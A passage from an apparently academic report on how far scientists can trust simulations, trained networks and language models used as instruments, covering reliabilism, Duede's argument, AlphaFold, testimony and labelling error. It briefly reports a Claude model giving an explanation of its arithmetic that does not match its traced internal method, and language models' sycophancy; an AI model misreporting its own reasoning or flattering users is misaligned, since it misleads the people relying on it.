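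The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl think that a blanket ban goes too far. Imagine two rival designs for a climate model, each with ten equally plausible settings. Five settings of the first design reproduce the observed warming, but only one setting of the second does. Before any tuning, the probability of getting the observed warming was:

P(data | first design) = 5/10

P(data | second design) = 1/10

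By Bayes' rule, the data multiply the odds in favour of the first design by five. The modellers also use the same data to decide which settings to keep. This doesn't count the data twice, because both results come from a single calculation.

Steele and Werndl's argument is sound but less reassuring than it may seem. The data favour one design over another, but they do not help to choose among the five settings that fit. If those settings behave like the two tunings in the table, the forecast depends on that choice. Whether tuning data can confirm a model therefore depends on what the model is for.

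Training a network means tuning its parameters, often millions or more, to fit the training data, so a good fit to that data is very weak evidence that the network is reliable. Developers test it on other data they have set aside, and they often have more to set aside than climate scientists do. They can withhold thousands of proteins or photographs, whereas climate scientists have only one history of the twentieth-century climate to test their models against.

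### Computational reliabilism

Since nobody can justify a simulation's result by going through the steps, Durán and Formanek look for the justification outside the simulation. They start from Alvin Goldman's version of reliabilism, in which a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is likely to be good too. That does not follow if a bad machine made today's good cup by luck.

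Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process. Goldman does not require her to know that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want reasons, and they list four sources for them:

1. verification and validation;
2. robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result;
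3. a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
4. expert knowledge.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic, although climate scientists have to rely on it where data are scarce. The sources of trust in a simulation must themselves be reliable, so a sceptic can ask for evidence that they are, and then ask why that evidence should be trusted. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. The problem resembles the experimenters' regress, and in practice scientists stop asking when they have no particular reason for doubt.

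Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He now calls the sources reliability indicators and sorts them into three types: technical performance, the use of scientific knowledge, and acceptance after debate and testing in a wider community. His main warning is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs, of which some 1,120 showed people without a criminal conviction and the rest people who were wanted or convicted. It learned to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC. This means that if someone picks one photograph from each group at random, the network ranks the "criminal" one higher about 95% of the time. (Durán describes it as 95% accuracy, which is a different measure.)

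### The indicators applied to a trained network

Most of the checks used to verify a simulation have no equivalent for a trained network. The chemist could check her program against the exact solution of her equation, or at least watch it converge. A fish classifier has no equation for "trout" to solve. The exception is a network trained to imitate a known simulation, because developers can compare it with the original. For other networks, developers can check that the training code works as intended, that the network runs the same way on different machines, and that there are no mistakes in the set-up. Wu and Zhang assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and retrained their network, and its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. This was a sensible check that the network was not just memorising photographs, but it could not show that the original labels had anything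 to do with faces.

When nobody can follow a model's steps, trust in it has to rest almost entirely on validation. A network is often easier to test on new cases than a simulation is, but the tests support trust only within the range they cover. Validation also requires a measurand, the quantity the instrument is supposed to measure. Wu and Zhang's labels recorded what police and courts had done, and the face contained no quantity called criminality for the network to measure.

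Robustness analysis works best when the models differ in their assumptions. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared. One tracked individual people and the other tracked whole populations connected by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both. It reached a larger share of people in the population model, by 5 to 10%, and the researchers could trace this difference to the model's assumption that people mix evenly.

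A retrained network usually learns from the same data as the original, even if its architecture is different. Wu and Zhang's network performed as well after they changed its architecture, so the pattern it found was evidently a robust feature of their photographs. But that pattern could still have come from any difference between the two groups of pictures, including how they were collected. Ajelli and colleagues traced a disagreement to an assumption, but nobody could do that with two such networks.

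Developers learn from the history of past implementations which methods tend to work. That history includes failures such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. For networks, the history applies mainly to the architecture and the training method, because each retraining produces new weights that have no track record. A good record in one place may also not carry over to another. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors.

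Experts who build a simulation choose its equations and can defend each assumption. With a network, they choose the data, labels and tests and can judge whether an output is plausible, but they can't inspect the assumptions the network has learned. Their choices still matter a great deal. A criminologist could have told Wu and Zhang before any training that a conviction depends on laws, policing and social conditions, so a high score would prove nothing about faces.

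A network can have good indicators of reliability, but they overlap more than a simulation's do. A modeller who has verified her code and validated her equations has two separate reasons for trust. Most of a network's indicators depend on its performance on known cases, whether in tests, after retraining or in earlier use. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who regards simulations as instruments, raises a related objection to computational reliabilism. He argues that people need to know how a technical device fails in order to judge it, and that they have to look inside it to find out.

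The same output can also lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) gives the example of a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A developer who knows the system's limits takes this as a strong hint, while a new user may take it as a certainty. Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism never states how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They think the threshold should depend on what is morally at stake.

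### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that a single error of the kind he calls statistically insignificant but serious can be enough to withdraw trust in a system. When someone who is usually right occasionally makes an outrageous mistake, we begin to doubt that she knows what she is talking about. A reliabilist, by contrast, counts how often a system is right, so one terrible mistake among thousands of good results hardly changes her assessment.

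Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) takes this objection seriously and illustrates it with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. The guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. It stored a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Because Ariane 5 flew a different path, the number exceeded that limit, and about 37 seconds after launch the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

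His other case is NarxCare, a program that scores patients for possible drug misuse. It wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name.

Durán proposes four conditions under which people can keep, suspend or revise their trust after such an error:

- If the error does not recur when someone runs the system again under similar conditions, it was bad luck, and the system may still be reliable.
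- An indicator counts only in the conditions for which it holds. When people began to wear masks in the pandemic, users of face recognition should have suspended their trust until someone restored the old conditions or adapted the system.
- People may rely on an indicator until a better one undermines it, and then they have to switch. In the case of the "criminal" faces, an indicator based on theories of crime should replace one based on facial measurements.
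- Where an indicator was missing altogether, debate and checking by the relevant community can overrule the others. In Kathryn's case, her doctors should have looked at her medical history.

Running the system again helps little with most trained networks. A classifier normally gives the same output for the same photograph every time, so nearly all its errors will count as systematic. That is correct, but it means the other conditions have to deal with those errors. Suspending trust under new conditions is sound advice for masks, which everyone can see, but it is much harder to follow when a biologist can't tell whether her protein is unlike those in the training data. A better indicator helps only after somebody has thought of it.

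The two cases also suggest that errors that are rare on average are often common in particular kinds of cases, as with the ecologist's photographs from murky water. A program like NarxCare could be right about nearly all patients and still wrong about most of those whose pets take controlled drugs, and the guidance software would have failed again on any later flight with the same trajectory. A reliabilist can therefore meet part of Humphreys's objection by asking how reliable the system is for cases like the one at hand. But she has to know which group the case belongs to, and no one at NarxCare seems to have considered prescriptions for pets.

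Durán grants that his conditions will probably not cover every serious error, and that his appeal to the community is a partial return to a human-centred theory of knowledge. He also asks whether Humphreys wants more certainty than any theory can provide, and limits the extra checking to critical outputs, since checking everything would defeat the purpose of using the program. This checking would have worked for Kathryn, because her doctors knew from the flag which output to check and could compare it with the pharmacy records. But if the program had failed to flag a patient who was in danger, its output would not have prompted anyone to check.

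## Whether a trained model is an instrument, an expert or neither

Scientists have long relied on instruments and on each other, and they can usually explain why. In the 2022 paper where he raises his doubts about calling AI models instruments, Duede asks whether any of those reasons also applies to a trained network. He assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, because the results are too good to dismiss, but he disputes that the justification is one philosophers already know.

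### Duede's argument

The argument works by elimination:

1. A track record alone does not justify trust in a network.
2. People trust some instruments because a physical process links the reading to the world. A network's output does not get its reliability from such a process.
3. People trust other instruments because they carry out a procedure whose principles somebody knows. Nobody knows the principles of the procedure a network has learned.
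4. People trust experts because experts have reasons that others can examine. Nobody can examine a network's reasons, if it has any.
5. Scientists are nevertheless justified in trusting some networks.
6. So this justification must be of a new kind.

The track record in the first premise could be that of deep learning in general, but nobody can compile it because developers rarely report the networks that failed. It would also be weak evidence about any particular network. A single network's score on unseen cases is more relevant, but Duede thinks underspecification and heavy tails make it insufficient. Other philosophers disagree. Sam Baron holds that a sound inductive basis is enough for trusting an AI system nobody can explain, and Robertson (2025) largely agrees in *AI, Trust and Reliability*.

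Duede illustrates the second premise with a Geiger counter, which has an electric field across a tube of inert gas. When radiation knocks an electron out of an atom, the field drives that electron into other atoms, which lose electrons too, and the resulting avalanche produces a pulse that the device can count. If the voltage is high enough, this happens regardless of what anyone believes about radiation. Litmus also works regardless of its users' beliefs, and alchemists tested for acids with it centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. A network's output doesn't depend on the physics of its chip in this way, since someone with unlimited time could work out the same output on paper.

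Simulations are his main example for the third premise. Their users know the equations, the numerical method and the conditions under which the method works. But developers do not know what rule a network has learned, so they cannot work out where that rule stops applying.

For the fourth premise, Duede imagines a mathematician who tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but he knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that referees have approved the paper. These facts support the theorem only because somebody has examined the proof. The philosopher John Hardwig wrote in 1985 that the "chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", and with a network it ends in weights that nobody can read as an argument.

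### What Galileo had besides a track record

The telescope is a hard case for the second premise. Duede himself points out that seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, and that the optics of the time could not adequately explain refraction. Galileo improved his telescopes anyway. According to Duede, astronomers could trust telescopes without such a theory because they had good reason to believe that a continuous physical process connected the image with the object.

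An astronomer could have had several reasons to trust what a telescope showed in the sky. Anyone with a telescope can count the windows on a distant tower, then walk over and count them again. Many such checks add up to a track record, but only for objects on Earth. An astronomer can also experiment on the telescope itself. If he covers the lens, the image disappears. If he turns the tube about its axis and the bright spots turn with it, they are probably flaws in the glass. These tests show that light from outside causes the image, and they help to separate what is in the sky from what the telescope adds. Jupiter's moons also moved in a regular pattern, which a bad lens was very unlikely to produce.

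Trust in the telescope therefore rested on more than its track record, but the additional support came from experiments and the pattern of the results. The fact that telescopes work by a physical process added little, since those with bad lenses do too.

Developers can experiment on a network too. They can cover the trout in a photograph, or replace the gravel with sand, and see whether the label changes. Duede anticipates the comparison in a footnote and replies that people calibrate some physical instruments by experiment, whereas networks are mathematical functions. This is true, but it does not explain why people should learn less from experiments on a function than from experiments on a lens.

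A better reason for the difference is the number of things that might affect the output. How a lens bends light depends mainly on its shape, its material and the colour of the light, so a modest number of tests covers most of what it will do. A photograph has millions of pixels, and a network may respond to almost any combination of them. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful patch to print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then labelled the scene a toaster, largely regardless of the lighting, the camera angle and the other objects. Testing the classifiers on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this.

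### Training data as a link to the world

Real proteins causally influenced AlphaFold's weights. Proteins scattered X-rays, laboratories worked out their shapes, and the developers adjusted the network until it reproduced those shapes. Whether this is the right kind of causal link depends on what makes something a measuring instrument.

Boge argues in *Models* that changes in the measured system must cause the changes in the instrument. He imagines a clairvoyant physicist who knows in advance which states a system will go through and sets a dial to match. The dial is always right, but it measures nothing because the system does not move it.

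Boge writes about scientific models and simulations, but his condition also distinguishes some trained networks from others. The biologist gives AlphaFold a sequence of letters, and she gets the same predicted shape even if the protein in her test tube has misfolded or she has lost the sample. Other proteins influenced the weights, but hers affects the output only through the sequence she typed. Likewise, the lake affects the ecologist's language model only through her description. With her underwater camera, by contrast, a different fish reflects different light, which may change the classifier's label.

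Boge would not count even that label as a reading. He accepts the raw digital signal in a particle detector as an instrument's indication, but once a computer has transformed the signal using background physics, he considers the result an inference. On this view, the camera provides the reading, and "trout" is inferred from it. He also thinks that when a measuring instrument does something unexpected, people should be able to recognise the measured system as the cause. A surprise in a simulation comes from the model, the code or the hardware. A strange label on a photograph could come from a strange fish or a fault in the network, and people can't tell which from the label alone.

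Why not simply call models measuring instruments of another sort? The philosopher Margaret Morrison has done so, using the example of a pendulum. Physicists can find the acceleration due to gravity, g, from the pendulum's length ℓ and the time T it takes to swing back and forth:

g = 4π²ℓ / T²

A pendulum 1 metre long with a period of 2.006 seconds gives a value of 9.81 metres per second squared for g, the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is approximate, and a precise result requires further models to correct for what it leaves out. Morrison counts these models as part of the measuring instrument because nobody can measure g this way without them. Boge replies that something can be indispensable without being part of the instrument. A coffee maker would be indispensable if the only technician who could run the experiment could not function without coffee.

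Boge calls models "cognitive instruments", which help people reason about what they measure, even when the models are partly false, as the ideal gas law is. But he ties cognitive instruments to understanding, so a trained network doesn't fit the category well. An engineer who uses the gas law understands how pressure depends on volume and can apply that to a new design, whereas a biologist who downloads a predicted structure gets the answer without learning how it depends on the sequence. Boge's distinction gives a good reason to deny that AlphaFold measures proteins, but it doesn't offer another category that AlphaFold fits well.

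### Looking inside the network

Duede's third and fourth premises depend on how much people can find out about a network's inner workings. In 2022 he had in mind methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. These maps describe how a network responds near one input but do not reveal a general rule. They could also be misleading. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones in 2018, some saliency maps hardly changed.

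Researchers have since learned to trace intermediate steps. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how one of the company's Claude models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The output was "Austin". They found a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponded to Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the output became "Sacramento". This is an intervention in Hacking's sense, like staining a cell. Elana Simon and James Zou used a related method on ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, and found internal patterns that matched known binding sites and structural motifs.

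Such results weaken the fourth premise, because for some outputs people can now examine something that resembles a reason. Asking the model for its reason is a poor substitute for this examination. Lindsey's team traced how the same model added 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. But when they prompted the model to explain its method, it output the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one.

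The third premise holds up better. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each tracing explains a single output. People who know how a mercury thermometer works can tell where to expect failures, but knowing that a model reaches its answer about Dallas through "Texas" doesn't tell them which geography questions it will get wrong. Žliobaitė adds that explaining an output may do little to clarify whether the measurement is valid for a given purpose. For example, a saliency map might confirm that a classifier relies on the spots on a fish's side, but char also have spots.

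Duede expected something like this research to supply the missing justification. He noted that its methods apply scientific observation and experiment to the network itself. That seems a promising way to earn trust, but it is less clearly a new kind of justification. Telescope makers also experimented on a device they could not explain, though they had far fewer things to vary.

### Inference inside the device

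Žliobaitė focuses more on where inference takes place than on what kind of thing an AI model is. A chemist reads a thermometer and then draws conclusions. With a learned instrument, some inference happens before any reading, when developers choose the training data, the labels and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Žliobaitė regards these choices as part of the measuring procedure.

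Two teams might train classifiers for the ecologist's camera. When the first team's experts are unsure whether a young fish is a trout or a char, they label it a trout, while the second team's experts leave such fish out. Each classifier might score well against its own team's labels, yet the two would report different shares of trout from the same photographs. Collecting more photographs would not remove the difference, because the teams have in effect chosen slightly different measurands. This is one way to understand Žliobaitė's claim that uncertainty about a learned procedure helps determine what counts as a measurement outcome. In classical measurement, uncertainty only limits what people may conclude from the outcome.

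Replication also becomes harder to interpret. Two systems with the same name may differ in their training data or their latest update, so two laboratories can get different results without either making an experimental mistake. The people who could spot a bad assumption often never see it. For example, computer scientists build many of the systems for analysing medical images, and clinicians adopt them without full access to the training data or a systematic account of how the systems fail. Žliobaitė worries that users will substitute a confidence score for their own judgement, much as researchers have done with thresholds for statistical significance.

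People built assumptions into older instruments too, such as the muon trigger in the neutral-current detector. Žliobaitė's diagnosis applies best where training has produced an assumption that nobody wrote. It also explains, without attributing intentions to the system, why people hesitate between calling it an "instrument" and an "agent", since it does part of a scientist's work. Žliobaitė's remedy is to make the scope and assumptions of learned instruments explicit, which is harder because developers can state only the assumptions they know about.

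### Zakharova's trilemma

The philosopher Zakharova asks in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* whether the untested AlphaFold predictions that scientists rely on are scientific knowledge. She sets out three claims that look plausible separately but that she thinks cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
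3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Halley's comet illustrates the second claim. Astronomers know it will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit. By contrast, Zakharova imagines a guru who keeps correctly predicting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. We would not call the guru's next prediction scientific knowledge, or give the guru the prize. For the third claim, she imagines a black box full of information falling from the sky. It would be absurd to count its contents as scientific knowledge while nobody can open it.

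Together, the three claims require AlphaFold's predictions to follow from a known principle of protein folding, but no human knows one. Sceptics can reject the first claim and treat the predictions as hypotheses, as Terwilliger and colleagues recommend. Zakharova rejects the third, suggesting that AlphaFold has implicitly grasped a principle of folding and that this principle can be part of scientific knowledge even though it is hidden from everyone.

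To defend this, she turns to the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise. For Bird, something counts as knowledge if it can be stated as a proposition, there are mechanisms for filtering out falsehoods, and it feeds into further work. A textbook in a library can therefore contain scientific knowledge even when nobody is thinking about its contents.

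But somebody can read the textbook. Zakharova replies that access matters only because it has so far helped knowledge to play its role. That may be right about the predicted structures, which biologists inspect, use and sometimes correct. It is less convincing for the hidden principle, because no referee has seen it and no rival laboratory has tried to refute it.

Zakharova assumes for the sake of argument that the principle exists, but she grants that AlphaFold might instead exploit shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. If so, her second claim would imply that the predictions are not scientific knowledge, however accurate they are. It would be strange if the scientific standing of 200 million predictions depended on a fact about the network that nobody can check and that doesn't affect their accuracy.

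The second claim is easier to drop. Zakharova's main argument for it is an analogy with a lottery. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still does not know that her own ticket will lose. Likewise, she argues, a success rate does not give anyone knowledge about a particular protein. But applied strictly, this argument would also have ruled out knowledge from early thermometer readings. Regnault's contemporaries had no thermodynamic definition of temperature and relied on how well their instruments had agreed in the past. It seems more reasonable to count an untested prediction as knowledge when the error has been small in cases of the same kind, and to call it a hypothesis otherwise. Deciding which cases are of the same kind would still be difficult, but this approach does not require a principle that nobody knows.

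### Who can answer for a claim?

Duede treats trust in experts as a matter of reasons, while other philosophers also treat it as a matter of responsibility. Hardwig argued that when scientists divide their work, no member of a team can vouch for the whole result, and each member's justification depends partly on trust in the others. In 1991 he called the trustworthiness of colleagues "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

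Koskinen calls this the necessary trust view, and uses "trust" in a demanding sense that applies only to those who can betray us. A climber relies on her rope and is disappointed if it breaks, but the rope has not betrayed her as a colleague who invents data would. Scientists can't double-check everything, so they need colleagues who are capable of betrayal but choose to be honest. They also need those colleagues to make acceptable value judgements, such as whether it is worse to miss a decline in trout or to raise a false alarm. Training, peer review and careful records help keep this trust from being blind, although each also depends on somebody's honesty.

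On this view, scientists can rely on an instrument they do not understand if they can trust someone who understands how it works and can answer for it. A chemist can trust the maker of her thermometer, just as people crossing a bridge trust its engineers. Koskinen argues that this breaks down with an opaque network. The network can't take responsibility, and its developers can't take full, informed responsibility for workings they do not understand. Scientists then depend on the network in the way they used to depend only on people, without anyone they can trust to answer fully for how it works.

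Koskinen considers whether a scientist and a network could together form one extended agent, with the scientist answering for the whole. The philosopher Andy Clark points out that people use their own memories without monitoring how they work. Koskinen replies that science holds memory to a higher standard than everyday life does. Historians, for instance, do not simply accept recollections as evidence. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but could not catch a subtler error that was equally important.

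Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks Koskinen's condition for taking responsibility is too strict. If taking responsibility for a system required understanding everything relevant inside it, parents could not be responsible for a three-year-old, whose brain is more complex than any AI system. Scientists could not take responsibility for themselves either, since nobody is aware of all their own background assumptions. Peters proposes instead that people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He also warns that Koskinen's stricter condition could excuse AI companies from answering for their products.

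The example of the child is less helpful than it looks, because science needs someone to answer for claims, not just for damage. Parents can pay for a neighbour's window that their three-year-old breaks, but if the child says there is a fox in the garden, they can't vouch for that without going to look. Peters's weaker condition does cover claims, but only where developers have established that the system is reliable. A company can accept liability for predictions about any protein, but it can vouch only for predictions within the tested range.

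Koskinen has a further argument. Nobody needs to know what went on in a scientist's mind, because she can give a public justification that stands on its own. Peters replies that researchers often rationalise after the fact, and that software can produce similar explanations for a network's outputs. But the two explanations do different jobs. Suppose a biologist hits on a hypothesis in a dream and later defends it with measurements. Others can judge the measurements, and the dream is irrelevant. An explanation of which pixels influenced a classifier describes the classifier, and gives no independent evidence that the fish is a trout. (Koskinen accepts Duede's later point that opacity does no harm when people justify a network's suggestion by other means.)

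After Koskinen answered, Peters accepted in a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), that science needs trust between people but still denied that opacity prevents them from taking responsibility. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen's argument and concludes that AI poses no new problem of this kind. Peters is right that full understanding is too strict a requirement, but someone still has to be able to defend the particular claim, as Koskinen argues, and a developer's general assurances are not always enough for that.

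### AI systems as witnesses

A language model's output looks more like a colleague's remark than a number on a display, which raises the question of whether the model testifies. Most philosophers of testimony would say it does not. Elizabeth Fricker notes that we do not say a thermometer testifies to the temperature or tree rings to a tree's age. Ernest Sosa comes close to the opposite view, because he thinks people gain knowledge from both instruments and speakers by relying on their regular connection with the truth.

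In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) find Sosa's view too optimistic because people say many false things. They propose an intermediate category, "quasi-testimony", for assertion-like outputs from machines, which recognises that machines differ from people. They described machine assertions as scripted, tied to one context and never playful, which is no longer true of language models. Two other differences they listed remain important, since machines still make different kinds of errors from people and lack a human speaker's moral worth.

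Fricker thinks passengers can believe an automated airport announcement because it passes on what is known about the departure times. But the model's answer to the ecologist about trout may combine many texts into a conclusion that no person has ever reached, so it may not pass on anyone's knowledge.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests that philosophers stop redefining testimony and instead model an AI system as if it were a human witness, keeping track of where the comparison holds. Scientists use one system as a model of another in the same way. Testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present systems probably lack, but this approach lets philosophers use the concepts of testimony without claiming that they literally apply to the AI system.

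This gives the ecologist some useful questions. She would ask whether a human adviser had expertise on lakes like hers or any reason to flatter her, and whether other advisers had reached the same view independently. The question about flattery also applies to language models, which tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). The question about independence needs more care with models than with people, since two models from different companies may have learned from the same texts. A human adviser who proved careless would risk their own reputation, whereas the ecologist risks hers if she repeats the model's conclusion in a paper.

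## Language models as measuring devices

Researchers often use language models to produce data rather than draw conclusions. Social scientists have models sort tweets into civil and uncivil, copy figures from articles into a table, or answer a questionnaire in place of a person. Each output is a single word or number, which a colleague can examine before accepting anything the researchers infer from it. Treating a language model as an instrument is most likely to work for tasks like these.

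Suppose the ecologist collects 2,000 online comments from anglers and wants to know how many report a decline in trout. She writes an instruction, called a prompt, and a model labels each comment "yes" or "no".

### What a label measures

Before a researcher can call a model's label wrong, she has to decide what counts as a report of few trout. "Caught nothing on Sunday" could come from a lake with few trout or from a poor angler. Unlike a thermometer, which responds to temperature whoever is holding it, a language model has no defined quantity to measure until someone writes a prompt, and each prompt defines a slightly different one. If the prompt doesn't cover a case, the label depends on the model's training in a way nobody can look up.

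People who label texts by hand have a similar problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, point out that two trained coders produce different labels from the same codebook, the written definitions they work from. In the same work, they tested models on articles that people had labeled by whether they conveyed a political threat. Even the best language model missed 52% of the articles labeled "unclear". The codebook may be as much at fault as the models, since a vaguely defined category has no definite true value.

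It is even harder to say what a simulated survey respondent measures. Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3, given descriptions of real Americans, reproduced patterns in their political answers. James Bisbee and colleagues found a year later that such answers vary too little and depend on the prompt. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated answers with the European Social Survey. The format of the answer scale determined whether the model ranked countries in the right order or in reverse. As the title suggests, the output mostly reflected assumptions about a country rather than its people's attitudes.

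*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) also found, in its own case study and in data from published work, that defensible research choices led to very different estimates, even for simple effects.

### Wording and chance

A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Users can usually adjust a setting called temperature, T, which changes the distribution before the draw:

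new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the ecologist gets "yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 69% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, she always gets "yes". The label then looks certain, although the underlying probability is still 0.6. Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a temperature of zero hides this uncertainty. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical output. In one experiment he cites, accuracy still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

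When a language model assigns short labels, its results often vary little from run to run. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran the model Gemma 4 three times on political advertisements, and its F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The choice of model usually affects the results far more.

Messing measured how much more in a safety test where three language models judged 141 responses from other models. He drew up something like the chemist's uncertainty budget. In simplified form:

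variance of the average = σ²(texts)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(models)/M + interactions

The choice of judging model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences between judges on particular texts accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12.4%. A phrase that makes one model stricter can make another more lenient, so advice about wording may not transfer between models.

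With one prompt and one model, V and M are both 1, and labelling more texts does not change the second and third terms. The usual standard error omits both terms, and it was 53–70% smaller than the corrected figure in Messing's safety test and in a second test on political ideology.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes a simple check called inter-prompt reliability. A researcher labels the same texts using several differently worded prompts with the same meaning, then calculates how often the labels agree, as she would for human coders. Low agreement is a clear warning, but high agreement is less informative because a model can make the same mistake under every wording.

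### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

A model can label nearly all texts correctly and still lead a researcher to a false conclusion. Say 1,000 of the anglers' comments come from the north shore and 1,000 from the south shore, and that 20% on each side really report a decline. The model catches all of these. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other comments from the north and 12% of those from the south, where anglers joke more:

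| | True reports | False flags | Share labelled "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 16 | 21.6% |
| South | 200 | 96 | 29.6% |

The model is right about 94.4% of the comments, but the ecologist finds a gap of 8 percentage points between the shores where none exists. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 samples.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, looked for such mistakes by repeating 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels produced a significant effect where the human labels did not, or if they missed or reversed an effect that the human labels showed.

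Averaged over hypotheses with and without a real effect, labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions in 31% of cases, compared with 50% for the smallest models and 53% for random labels. Some of these errors occurred near the significance threshold, where changing a few labels can determine whether a result is significant, but error rates were also high for clear results. In one task, half the conclusions were wrong even though the labels had an F1 score of 0.93.

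Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation their analysis explained. I don't find this very reassuring, because the analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation. The only prompt choices it considered were whether the prompt contained examples and how detailed it was, and it had no term for different phrasings of the same instruction. A dishonest researcher could exploit the freedom to choose a model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a significant difference.

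Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still have the problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had five models, including GPT-5.5, label about 2,900 tweets by US legislators as civil or uncivil, once with examples in the prompt and once without. According to the human labels, Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats. In all ten sets of model labels, Republicans were more uncivil, and the difference was significant in eight. Checking one model against the other four would not have revealed the error.

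Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, traced a similar failure to the word "you". They used 1.25 million news-site comments that human raters had judged for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more.

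This bias created a false trend, because replies deep in a thread address somebody more often than opening comments do, and so the model flagged more of them. Its labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas the human labels showed a fall of 0.12 points. Relabelling a sample changed only 2.4% of the flags and barely moved the trend, so averaging repeated runs would not have helped. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person, two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

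Researchers usually validate a labelling model by its overall agreement with people, but Yue and Vance proved that high agreement can guarantee very little. A model could score a very high 0.9 on Cohen's kappa, a common scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and still produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

The adoption figures at the start of this report had the same weakness before they were corrected. Trišović and colleagues used language models to classify citations. When they checked the raw labels, they found that these would have overstated the adoption of foundation models by 22% and their customisation by 124%, so they corrected for the errors.

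### Changing versions and leaked standards

A calibration certificate applies to one particular thermometer, but users of a commercial language model may not know which model they have. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera write that developers silently update models whose names contain "latest". They also describe an experiment in which Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling gave models the same labelling tasks over several months. The labels varied enough to affect the statistical results, except for those from an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the researchers had installed on their own machines. Its labels varied less than those of human coders.

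Providers also withdraw instruments altogether. Much of what researchers believe about toxic conversations comes from Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater that shuts down at the end of 2026. Trišović and colleagues found that open models still made up 78% of the foundation models scientists adopted, but the use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 through 2023, compared with 24% for open models.

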